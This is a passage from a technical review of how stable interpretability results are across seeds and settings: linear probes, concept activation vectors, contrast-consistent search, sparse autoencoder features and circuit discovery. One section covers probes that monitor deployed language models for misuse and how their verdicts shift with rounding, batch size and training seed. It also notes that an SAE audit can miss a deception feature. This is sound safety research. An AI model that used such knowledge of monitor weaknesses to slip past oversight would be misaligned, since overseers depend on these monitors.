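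Suppose encoding A gives 90 percent accuracy at complexity 1 and never improves, while encoding B gives 70 percent at complexity 1 and 97 percent from complexity 4. A researcher with a small probe would prefer A, and one with a large probe would prefer B. The curve of accuracy against complexity shows why they disagree and where the ranking changes. Pimentel and colleagues also summarize each curve by the area under it, the Pareto hypervolume, which requires setting a maximum complexity. With a maximum of 5, A has the larger area (3.60 versus 3.07), but with a maximum of 20, B does (17.62 versus 17.10). For this kind of reason, Pimentel and colleagues advise showing the whole curve alongside the area.

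Their experiments suggest that the task may matter more than the probe. On tagging and similar tasks, fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, sometimes appeared to encode more grammar than BERT. When the probe had to reconstruct the full grammatical structure of a sentence, models that use context did much better. Changing the probe's size would not have revealed this difference on a task that can nearly be solved from the word alone.

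### Directions that the training data leave open

Accuracy can be completely stable while the direction is almost random. Consider a linear probe on activations with 4,096 dimensions, a common size in language models, trained on 500 examples. It minimizes the squared error Σ(w·hᵢ − yᵢ)², where hᵢ is the activation vector of example i and yᵢ its label. The gradient is

2 Σ (w·hᵢ − yᵢ) hᵢ,

a weighted sum of the 500 activation vectors. Gradient descent can therefore change w only within the 500 dimensions that these vectors span. The other 3,596 dimensions are perpendicular to every training example, so whatever part of the random start lies there remains in the final weights. The two-weight example earlier had one such dimension, but here they make up 88 percent of the space.

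The final weights are w* + n, where w* is the solution with the smallest norm and n is the leftover part of the start. If the starting weights have a typical size s, the length of n is about s√3,596, or 60s. Leftovers from two seeds are nearly perpendicular, because two random vectors in so many dimensions almost always are. If w* has length 1, the cosine similarity of the two probes is about

1 / (1 + 3,596s²).

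| Initialization scale s | Length of the leftover part | Cosine similarity of two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.03 |

In every row, the two probes make identical predictions on the training examples, because n·hᵢ = 0 for all of them. The training loss is zero, so more steps change nothing. The problem may show up in accuracy on new examples, because a new activation usually has some part outside the 500 dimensions, where n adds a random amount to the score. If that part of the activation is small, accuracy hardly changes. But steering a model by adding the probe direction to its activations also adds n, which is nearly all of the vector at s = 0.1.

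If gradient descent starts from w = 0, there is no leftover part, so every run reaches w*. This is not guaranteed with Adam, which rescales each coordinate and can move the weights out of the 500 dimensions. Starting from zero also doesn't work for MLPs, because they can't learn properly if all their weights start at zero.

Weight decay also removes the leftover part, but only with enough steps. Suppose that s = 0.1 and that the step size times the penalty weight is 0.001, so each step shrinks the leftover part by 0.1 percent. If we ignore the penalty's slight effect on w*, the similarity between seeds rises from 0.03 to only 0.17 after 1,000 steps, but reaches 0.998 after 5,000. A researcher who adds weight decay but stops early may still report a mostly random direction.

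In logistic regression without a penalty, the directions from two seeds converge only because the learned part of the weight vector keeps growing, while the part left over from the random start does not. With a start at s = 0.1, the similarity between the two directions is still only 100/(100 + 36), or 0.74, when the learned part has reached length 10.

Agreement between seeds does not show that a different training sample would give the same direction. The 500 examples contain no information about the other 3,596 dimensions, where setting the weights to zero is a convention. Another sample of 500 would span different dimensions. If activations were spread evenly in all directions and the labels followed one true direction exactly, the smallest-norm solutions from the two samples would have a similarity of only about 500/4,096, or 0.12. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions,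 so real probes should agree better, but measuring how much better requires training on different samples.

### Concept activation vectors

Concept activation vectors, which are probe directions that stand for a concept, depend on the sample used to train the probe. To get one for "striped", a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images, and takes the direction of its weights. The researcher then measures whether moving an activation along this vector raises the score for a class such as "zebra". Drawing different random images changes the vector, even with a convex loss and full convergence.

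The simplest version, the average activation for the concept minus the average for the random images, shows how fast this variation shrinks. Let D be the length of the true difference and V the total variance of the random images' activations, summed over all dimensions. With the concept images fixed and N random images, two draws give vectors with a cosine similarity of about

D² / (D² + V/N).

If V is 50 times D², the similarity is 0.50 with 50 random images, 0.91 with 500 and 0.99 with 5,000. Random images are usually easy to get, but images of the concept are often scarce, and having few of them adds a similar error that more random images can't reduce. To check whether "zebra" depends on stripes, a user should therefore repeat the test with fresh random images and with different subsets of the striped ones.

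### Contrast-consistent search

The probes so far all need labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find out whether a model represents a statement as true when nobody can supply the answers. They write each yes-or-no question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activations for both. From each version they subtract the average over all questions, because otherwise the probe could just detect the final word. A linear probe then turns the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the statements are true, and training minimizes the average of

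(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the loss penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term favors confident answers. The loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9.

The CCS loss is not convex, and a probe that swaps "true" and "false" everywhere can do equally well, so two good runs may point in opposite directions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that at least two kinds of feature can satisfy the loss, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) shows that such probes can pick up other prominent features instead of knowledge. Burns and colleagues ran the search ten times for each case with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, at a learning rate of 0.01. They kept the run with the lowest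 loss, a choice that requires no labels. Across five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own adjusted answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels.

In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) trained 20 CCS probes for each of four sets of activations and five datasets, then measured how similar the probes' directions were. The average cosine similarity was 0.78. Three of the four sets of activations had averages between 0.84 and 0.88. The fourth, from GPT-Neo, averaged only 0.53, but CCS did not work on that model. Its accuracy there was 55 percent, slightly below the 56 percent for random directions. Where CCS worked, its runs agreed fairly well, though not well enough to treat one run's direction as exact.

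Choosing the run with the lowest loss makes the procedure more repeatable, but a low loss doesn't guarantee accuracy. For the model UnifiedQA, Burns and colleagues also used the loss to choose between activations from the encoder, which reads the question, and the decoder, which writes the answer. The loss was lower on the encoder. In Fry and colleagues' tests, however, CCS averaged 69 percent accuracy on the encoder and 83 percent on the decoder. On one dataset, its probabilities looked much more confident on the encoder, yet its accuracy there was 52 percent, compared with 98 percent on the decoder.

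Fry and colleagues also proposed a simpler loss. CCS decides between "yes" and "no" by the sign of θ·u, where θ is the probe's direction and u is the difference between the two activations for a question. A useful direction should therefore separate the members of each pair widely while keeping their midpoint near zero. With v for the sum of the two activations, the new loss is

−(1 − λ) × average of (θ·u)² + λ × average of (θ·v)², with ‖θ‖ = 1.

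This formula removes the need for restarts. Both averages are quadratic in θ, so the loss equals θᵀAθ for the matrix

A = λ × average of vvᵀ − (1 − λ) × average of uuᵀ.

The best unit vector is the eigenvector of A with the smallest eigenvalue, which standard software computes directly, so the user doesn't have to choose a seed, step size or stopping point. This vector is unique except for its sign, unless two eigenvalues tie for smallest. With λ = 0, it is the first principal component of the differences u, the direction along which they vary most. The user still has to choose λ. Fry and colleagues used labels to choose it, which partly defeats the method's purpose of avoiding them.

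| Method | Average accuracy | Average cosine similarity to CCS probes |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71.1% | 0.78 |
| New loss, λ chosen to match CCS | 71.8% | 0.63 |
| New loss, λ chosen for accuracy | 75.6% | 0.38 |
| First principal component of the differences | 73.1% | 0.17 |
| Probe trained with labels | 86.7% | 0.36 |

The principal component was slightly more accurate than CCS, although the two directions were nearly perpendicular. The accuracy of a direction found by one of these methods is therefore not evidence that it is the only "truth direction". Changing λ alone reduced the similarity from 0.63 to 0.38, so even if each objective has a unique solution, the result still depends on which objective the researcher chooses.

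### Probes that monitor language models

Recent papers on probes often report several seeds, but the seeds usually don't set the probe's starting weights. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which probes whether a model's answer is correct, uses three seeds to split the examples into training and test data. The standard deviation of the AUC was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models, but it rose to about 0.20 for two models when the probe was trained on one dataset and tested on another. That is large enough to turn a useful detector into one close to chance, which matters because developers now use probes to monitor deployed language models, for instance to detect misuse.

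Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained one copy of a model on correct answers and another on wrong ones, then trained a probe to tell their activations apart. For Gemma-2-2B, training the copies with three different seeds gave an average AUC of 0.9961 on a new set of questions, with a standard deviation of 0.0022. The probe was a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, so its starting weights should hardly matter. When Zolfaghari reworded the original questions, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.57 for all three seeds, so the probe depended on the wording even though its results varied little between seeds.

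Probe results also vary with the conditions under which the monitored model runs. A provider may train a probe on activations from one batch size (the number of texts a processor handles together) and use it with another, which slightly changes the rounding. Rounding also changes slightly when providers save memory with shorter number formats, such as bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 864 probes on three language models to detect spam or the sentiment of movie reviews. They covered three number formats, four depths, four positions in the text and three architectures. Khatri discarded 96 because Gemma-3-4B produced values too large for one format, then tested the other 768 with every available combination of format and batch size.

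For probes that read the end of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 points, or five reviews out of 1,066, and only 0.076 percent of verdicts changed. For probes that read the twentieth word piece of the model's reply, accuracy changed by 0.31 points on average, but 2.76 percent of verdicts changed. Nearly as many verdicts changed in one direction (6,671) as in the other (6,813), so their effects on accuracy mostly canceled out.

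Most of these changes came from differences in the generated text. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the first generated word piece in 2.1 percent of cases and the twentieth in a quarter. Across all comparisons, 12.9 percent of verdicts at the twentieth position changed when the generated text had diverged, compared with 0.15 percent when it matched at every recorded position. In the longer float32 format, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. The probes themselves were therefore robust to rounding on these tasks, and a provider who needs repeatable verdicts on generated text should first make the generation repeatable.

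Khatri trained each probe with only one seed. A complete rerun with the same seed reproduced every accuracy exactly, which shows that the software was deterministic but not how much the accuracies would change with another seed. This makes it hard to judge whether 0.47 points is a large difference. The gaps of 0.22 to 0.66 points for logistic regression in Zhou and Srikumar's experiment suggest that 0.47 points is ordinary variation for a linear probe, although their task and test set were different. Khatri's MLPs could well vary more between seeds than between number formats.

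No published study seems to have retrained a deployed monitor's probes from many seeds and counted the verdicts that change. Average accuracy would be a poor measure of these changes, because two probes that are each 95 percent accurate can disagree on up to 10 percent of cases. Monitors usually need a very low false-alarm rate, so developers set a high threshold, and small changes in a few extreme scores can decide which conversations a monitor flags. Spam and movie reviews are easy tasks on which most examples lie far from the boundary. On subtler misuse, more examples would lie close to the boundary, and both rounding and the training seed could change more verdicts than Khatri measured.

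## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features each time?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations usually learn partly different features. Published estimates of the share of features that both SAEs learn range from under 2 percent to over 90 percent, depending on the SAEs' settings and on what counts as the same feature.

An SAE turns an activation vector h into feature activations z and then rebuilds the vector:

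z = σ(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + c.

Each feature has two directions. Its row of the encoder matrix E determines which inputs activate it, and its column of the decoder matrix D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The activation rule σ is a ReLU in SAEs with an L1 penalty, keeps only the k largest entries in Top-k SAEs, and uses a separate learned threshold for each feature in JumpReLU SAEs. Studies of stability have mostly varied the seed, the sparsity level (λ or k) and the number of features, so there is little evidence on how the learning rate affects it.

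### When do two features count as the same?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used Hungarian matching twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of at most about 45 degrees. Such matches don't arise by chance, because in 768 dimensions even the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

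The pairing method makes little difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got almost the same matches when they took each feature's nearest neighbor in the other SAE. Requiring the encoder directions to match as well can matter far more. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits with three seeds. With common design choices, 48 percent of features had a decoder direction with a similarity above 0.7 to one in another run, but only 1.7 percent met the stricter standard of Paulo and Belrose.

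### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained two Top-k SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. Both received the same data in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 percent. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

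Larger SAEs and larger values of k reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were less seed-dependent than Top-k SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 reported more than 90 percent shared features partly because they used smaller SAEs with ReLU.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature comes back. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, and for each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. They also compared several types of SAE:

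| SAE type | Active features per input | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Top-k | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU version was the most stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. A higher matching threshold lowered the stable share and raised the unstable share for every type, but did not change which types were more stable. The unstable share of the main Top-k SAE leveled off at about 8 percent after training on 10 billion words and word pieces.

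Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They report a consistency of 0.80 for Top-k SAEs on language-model activations and argue that researchers should prioritize consistency. Their figure is an average over matched features, so many features could still have no counterpart. If 60 percent of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.55, the average would be 0.79, but 40 percent of the features would fall below the 0.7 threshold.

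### Do matched features have the same effect?

Two features can add the same direction to the reconstruction but respond to different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared how matched features affect the outputs of two vision transformers, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature's contribution at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the feature's match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the original feature's change, so a match that changed the output in the same direction but by half as much would just pass.

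| Layer | Features per SAE | All pairs that passed | Pairs with both similarities above 0.7 | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 20% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 52% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 79% | 89% |

Between 11 and 41 percent of the pairs that met the usual threshold had clearly different effects. The low figure for layer 6 may be partly due to unusually dense SAEs, with 552 features active on a typical patch.

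Li found that most outcomes could be predicted at the edited layer itself from

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the similarity of the two decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of the two features' activations across patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions and strengths are identical but ρ is only 0.8, the result is 0.4, well above the limit of 0.25. This rule was wrong for at most 1.3 percent of pairs in each of the three main tests. A user who wants to know whether two features are interchangeable should therefore compare their activations as well as their directions.

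### Why a subspace can be stable when its features are not

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features. They removed more unstable features to compensate for those features being active less than half as often. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11 percent of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent for unstable features and 32 percent for stable ones.

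However, the unstable features together spanned a similar subspace of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. The main directions of that subspace in one SAE also accounted for most of the unstable features in another.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The point (1, 3) is

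1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6).

Both SAEs reconstruct this point perfectly, using two features with a total activation of 4, so they have the same squared error and L1 penalty here. At other points one SAE or the other has a lower loss, but if the data cover the plane evenly, these differences cancel out and the seed determines which SAE is learned. The best one-to-one matching gives both pairs of features a similarity of 0.6, which is below the 0.7 threshold, so the SAEs count as having no features in common even though they describe the same plane.

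Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on synthetic activations with 32 dimensions. They created 100 true features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane, and summed eight features to make each example. SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly with every seed, since no combination of other features could easily replace one of them. The 20 features in the plane could substitute for one another and reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

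The synthetic model shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces most of the unstable features in GPT-2. Those had an effective dimension about 60 percent that of the whole space, far more than the two dimensions of a plane. The figure for the stable features was 80 percent, but part of that gap would arise anyway because there were about a fifth as many unstable features as stable ones.

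### The wrong sparsity level

A badly chosen sparsity level can make every run learn the same wrong features. Suppose two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), can occur together, but the SAE can use only one feature per input. For the input (1, 1), either true direction leaves a squared error of 1, while the mixed direction (0.71, 0.71) leaves none. If the two features occur together often enough, the SAE learns the mixed direction instead of the true ones.

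Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. SAEs with 11 active features found the true ones. With 18, many features were still correct but others were mixtures, and with 5, every feature was a mixture. The SAE with 5 active features had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions under the same limit, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would select the wrong one.

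Trying more seeds would not help when the limit is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that the true solution is then not even a local minimum. In a smaller test, an SAE that started at the true features moved away from them. Raising the limit later didn't fully repair the damage, but starting with the limit too high and then lowering it worked.

Nobody knows the true features of real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average absolute similarity between an SAE's own decoder directions, which should rise when many features contain parts of the same other features. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this similarity jumped once the number of active features fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few SAE features also did best near 200. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features. On one Gemma layer, the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of higher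 numbers of active features, so it is better for detecting when the number is too low than for finding the best number.

These results conflict with choosing k by how stable the features are. In the GPT-2 experiments, smaller values of k gave more stable features, so a user who maximized agreement between seeds would move toward the values that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low. However, the two studies used different models, and the best k for GPT-2 may well be lower than 200.

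### SAEs designed to be reproducible

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and the same activations, apart from the features' order and signs. The paper proves that agreement on the directions is not enough, because for some dictionaries (sets of decoder directions), two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features.

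They changed the Top-k SAE in three steps. First, they allowed negative activations, so that one feature can represent two opposite directions. Next, they added a penalty that keeps features used together from overlapping. They called this version iSAE. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer five times. On Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and k = 40, they found:

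| Version | Reconstruction error | Similarity of matched directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty (iSAE) | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On this model, negative activations produced the gain in stability, and the overlap penalty reversed part of it. On DINOv2, however, the penalty improved the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59. The five-step encoder reached an overlap of 0.997 on synthetic data but did worse than plain Top-k on real activations, which is a good reason not to rely on synthetic tests alone.

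Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, removed the encoder altogether. For each activation vector, their method ConSDL searches for the best feature activations by minimizing

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with all entries of z at least zero,

leaving out the constant term. With D fixed this problem is convex, although learning D as well is not. The method runs 30 steps of this search, readjusts the sizes of the active features without the penalty, and then updates D. Across two vision and two language models, the average similarity between seeds was 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for activations. The best of six other methods, which included iSAE, came within 2 percent on directions, but ConSDL was 13 percent better on activations.

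The search makes ConSDL slow. For the largest dictionaries on Pythia-160M, training took 10 times as long per token as for a Top-k SAE, and using the finished dictionary took 22 times as long. Choi and colleagues tested no model larger than about 160 million parameters.

Their experiments also show that a worse dictionary can get a higher consistency score. Without a penalty on similar features, ConSDL's directions on the image model CLIP had a similarity of 0.85 between seeds, but 5,564 of the 12,288 features were near-duplicates. With the penalty, the similarity fell to 0.78 and only one near-duplicate remained.

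Penalizing the size of the SAE's weights takes less compute. With an L2 penalty on a Top-k SAE for Pythia-70M, Jedryszek and Crook raised the share of features common to three seeds from under 2 percent to about 35 percent of those still in use. But about 90 percent of the features fell out of use, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at k = 40. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller SAE would have much of the same effect.

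Combining runs is another option. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed duplicates and built a new SAE from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs first.

### What follows for the claim to find true features

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than the complete list of a network's features that many researchers had hoped for. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms, at most one can be correct. Song and colleagues, by contrast, treat inconsistency as a fault that better training choices can largely correct.

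A single SAE does not give a complete list of a network's features, because training with another seed would find features that the first one missed. The network may still have definite features, since an SAE can fail to find features that exist, as Tang and colleagues showed for idealized activations. Two different SAEs can also both be correct. In the example with the plane, both describe the same activations correctly, so it would be a mistake to claim that the network uses one particular pair of directions. The stable features are probably not artifacts of the training method alone, because the stable share fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights.

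A convincing description of a feature is not evidence that the feature is stable across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Descriptions could also score highly for SAEs trained on the random GPT-2. A name can still be accurate for the one feature it describes, so seed dependence weakens claims that a feature is absent more than it weakens names. An auditor learns little from finding no deception feature in one SAE. If such a feature appeared in a quarter of runs, a set of three SAEs would lack it 42 percent of the time, and a set of ten would lack it 6 percent of the time.

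Steering needs only one feature that works, and a user can test that directly without training a second SAE. The seed matters when someone wants to reuse a result with a retrained SAE, and Li's experiments suggest repeating the test then. The wrong sparsity is a more serious problem for steering, because amplifying a mixed feature pushes the model toward several concepts at once. In Jedryszek and Crook's experiments, the L2 penalty raised steering success from 6.3 to 13.0 percent of attempts. However, they steered only with features that had a valid description, which 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalized SAE lacked. Counting those 115 as failures would reduce the 13.0 percent to 8 percent.

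A monitor depends on when a feature is active, so whether features activate on the same inputs matters more than whether their directions are similar. A fixed SAE gives the same reading every time, but retraining it can change which inputs raise an alarm even if the directions barely move. A stable feature can also miss cases. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with "s" that stays inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. They suggest that a probe trained with labels may be more reliable when the user already knows which concept to look for.

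## Do circuits found inside a network survive a change of settings?

Most circuit methods keep the edges with the highest scores, rather than running a search that could get stuck in a local optimum. The resulting circuits still vary a great deal, because a small error in a score can decide whether an edge is included.

### From one activation to a circuit

Let x be a prompt, x′ its corrupted version, aₑ(x) the activation that edge e carries and m the output measure, such as the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John". The exact effect of the edge is

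S(e) = m(x, with aₑ(x) replaced by aₑ(x′)) − m(x).

By the count of Méloux and colleagues, this takes two runs of the model for every edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and 100 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the approximation

S(e) ≈ (aₑ(x′) − aₑ(x)) · ∇m(x),

where the gradient is taken with respect to the edge's activation. This takes three passes through the model per prompt, however many edges there are. The approximation is good only if the output changes at a steady rate as the activation moves from one value to the other. A variant called EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, as Integrated Gradients does for pixels.

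| Step | What the user chooses | Kind of setting |
|---|---|---|
| Collect prompt pairs | wording; type of corruption | objective |
| Draw a sample of them | number of prompts; seed | solver |
| Replace an activation | corrupted value, dataset average or zero | objective |
| Measure the effect | score gap, probability gap or another measure | objective |
| Estimate the effect | exact, EAP or EAP-IG; number of points | solver |
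| Combine over prompts | sum or median | objective |
| Select edges | number of edges or score threshold | objective |

Méloux and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts is about half the mean effect. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeds the mean.

The selection step turns this noise into different circuits. Suppose two edges near the cutoff have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and each edge's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 100 prompts gives each average a standard error of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge still scores higher 36 percent of the time. Halving the standard deviation to 0.5 would lower this to 24 percent, as would using four times as many prompts.

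### New samples of prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI, the "Mary and John" task), subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, where the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year. They made 100 resampled datasets by drawing prompts from the original set with replacement, so some prompts were repeated and others left out. They ran EAP-IG on each dataset and averaged the Jaccard index over all pairs of resulting circuits. In separate tests, they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

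| Task and model | Resampled | New datasets | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

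The overall averages were 0.561 for resampling and 0.799 for paraphrasing, but the resampling average includes the agreement prompts, which were not paraphrased. For the five cases with both figures, the averages are 0.43 and 0.80, a wider gap.

Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording, while individual edges fluctuate with the sample. But the two tests probably differed in more than the type of variation. On IOI, Llama's circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66 percent of prompts in the resampling test but only 16 percent in the paraphrasing test. Resampling alone is unlikely to make circuits that much worse, so the underlying prompts may have differed too.

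They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Two circuits of equal size reach 0.8 when they share 89 percent of their edges, which is demanding for circuits with several hundred edges. Of the eight cases, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passes, and the threshold is nearly meaningless there because the circuit has a single edge.

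### Seven configurations on one task

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the Greater-Than task, they compared seven circuits with the group's "median" circuit, which had 28 edges. We can use each circuit's size and its Jaccard index with the median circuit to calculate how many edges the two share and how high the index could have been.

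| Estimator | Combined by | Replacement value | Edges | Error | Jaccard index | Shared edges | Highest possible index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | average | 28 | 0.19 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | average at each position | 33 | 0.41 | 0.298 | 14 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | corrupted | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 | 16 | 0.57 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | median | corrupted | 10 | 0.20 | 0.086 | 3 | 0.36 |
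| EAP-IG, activations | sum | corrupted | 17 | 0.20 | 0.098 | 4 | 0.61 |
| Gradients at both ends only | sum | corrupted | 16 | 0.20 | 0.419 | 13 | 0.57 |
| EAP | sum | corrupted | 23 | 0.20 | 0.417 | 15 | 0.82 |

The lowest index, 0.086, comes from two circuits, of 10 and 28 edges, that share 3 edges. If the larger circuit had contained all 10 edges of the smaller one, the index would still have been only 0.36. The difference in size therefore explains part of the low figure, but 7 of the smaller circuit's 10 edges are missing from the larger one.

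A difference in size can also lower the index when one circuit contains all of the other. Changing the replacement value from the average to the corrupted activation gave an index of 0.571, although the larger circuit contained all 16 edges of the smaller one. For the base Llama model on IOI, one configuration returned a circuit of 448 edges that included all 7 edges of the median circuit, but their index was only 0.016.

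The table also shows what happens when only one setting changes. The 17-edge run used the same settings as the 16-edge run, except that it interpolated between activations instead of inputs. Only 4 of its edges are in the 28-edge circuit, which contains the entire 16-edge circuit, so the 17-edge and 16-edge circuits share at most 4 edges, for an index of at most 0.14. The two estimators approximate the same effect, so at least one of them is inaccurate here. More careful computation should resolve this kind of disagreement.

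Changing only the sum to a median gives an index of at most 0.13, but here both circuits can be correct. An edge that matters a lot for 40 percent of the prompts and not at all for the rest has a large sum and a median of zero. The replacement value also changes what patching tests. A corrupted activation tests whether the edge carries information about this particular year, while an average tests whether it carries anything that varies across the dataset.

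Méloux and colleagues studied the corruption itself by adding random noise to the model's representation of the prompt. On GPT-2 small, they varied the noise amplitude from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic near 0.2. Small amplitudes identify edges that respond to slight changes, while large ones identify edges that matter when the prompt is nearly destroyed, so there may be no single circuit that is correct at every amplitude.

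The similar errors in the table may not show that very different circuits explain the model equally well. The five circuits with corrupted replacement values had between 10 and 23 edges, but their average divergence from the full model's probabilities was also the same to two digits. On IOI, five circuits with 3 to 12 edges all had an error of 0.69. The scores are probably similar because circuits this small barely affect the output, so each score mostly reflects what the model does when nearly everything is patched. Scoring an empty circuit would test this.

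The most important edges are more stable across settings. Across 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, found while varying many settings at once, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared at all. The edge from the second-to-last MLP block to the output appeared in 92 percent of the circuits. Claims about such edges are much safer than claims about a circuit's full list of edges.

### How much circuit size explains

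Mahale ran 15,840 configurations on the IOI task with GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.04, which Mahale describes as near-disjoint. But the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and in 47 percent of pairs one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other. The index for those pairs could not have exceeded 0.04 even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one. The median is therefore weak evidence about whether circuits of similar size agree.

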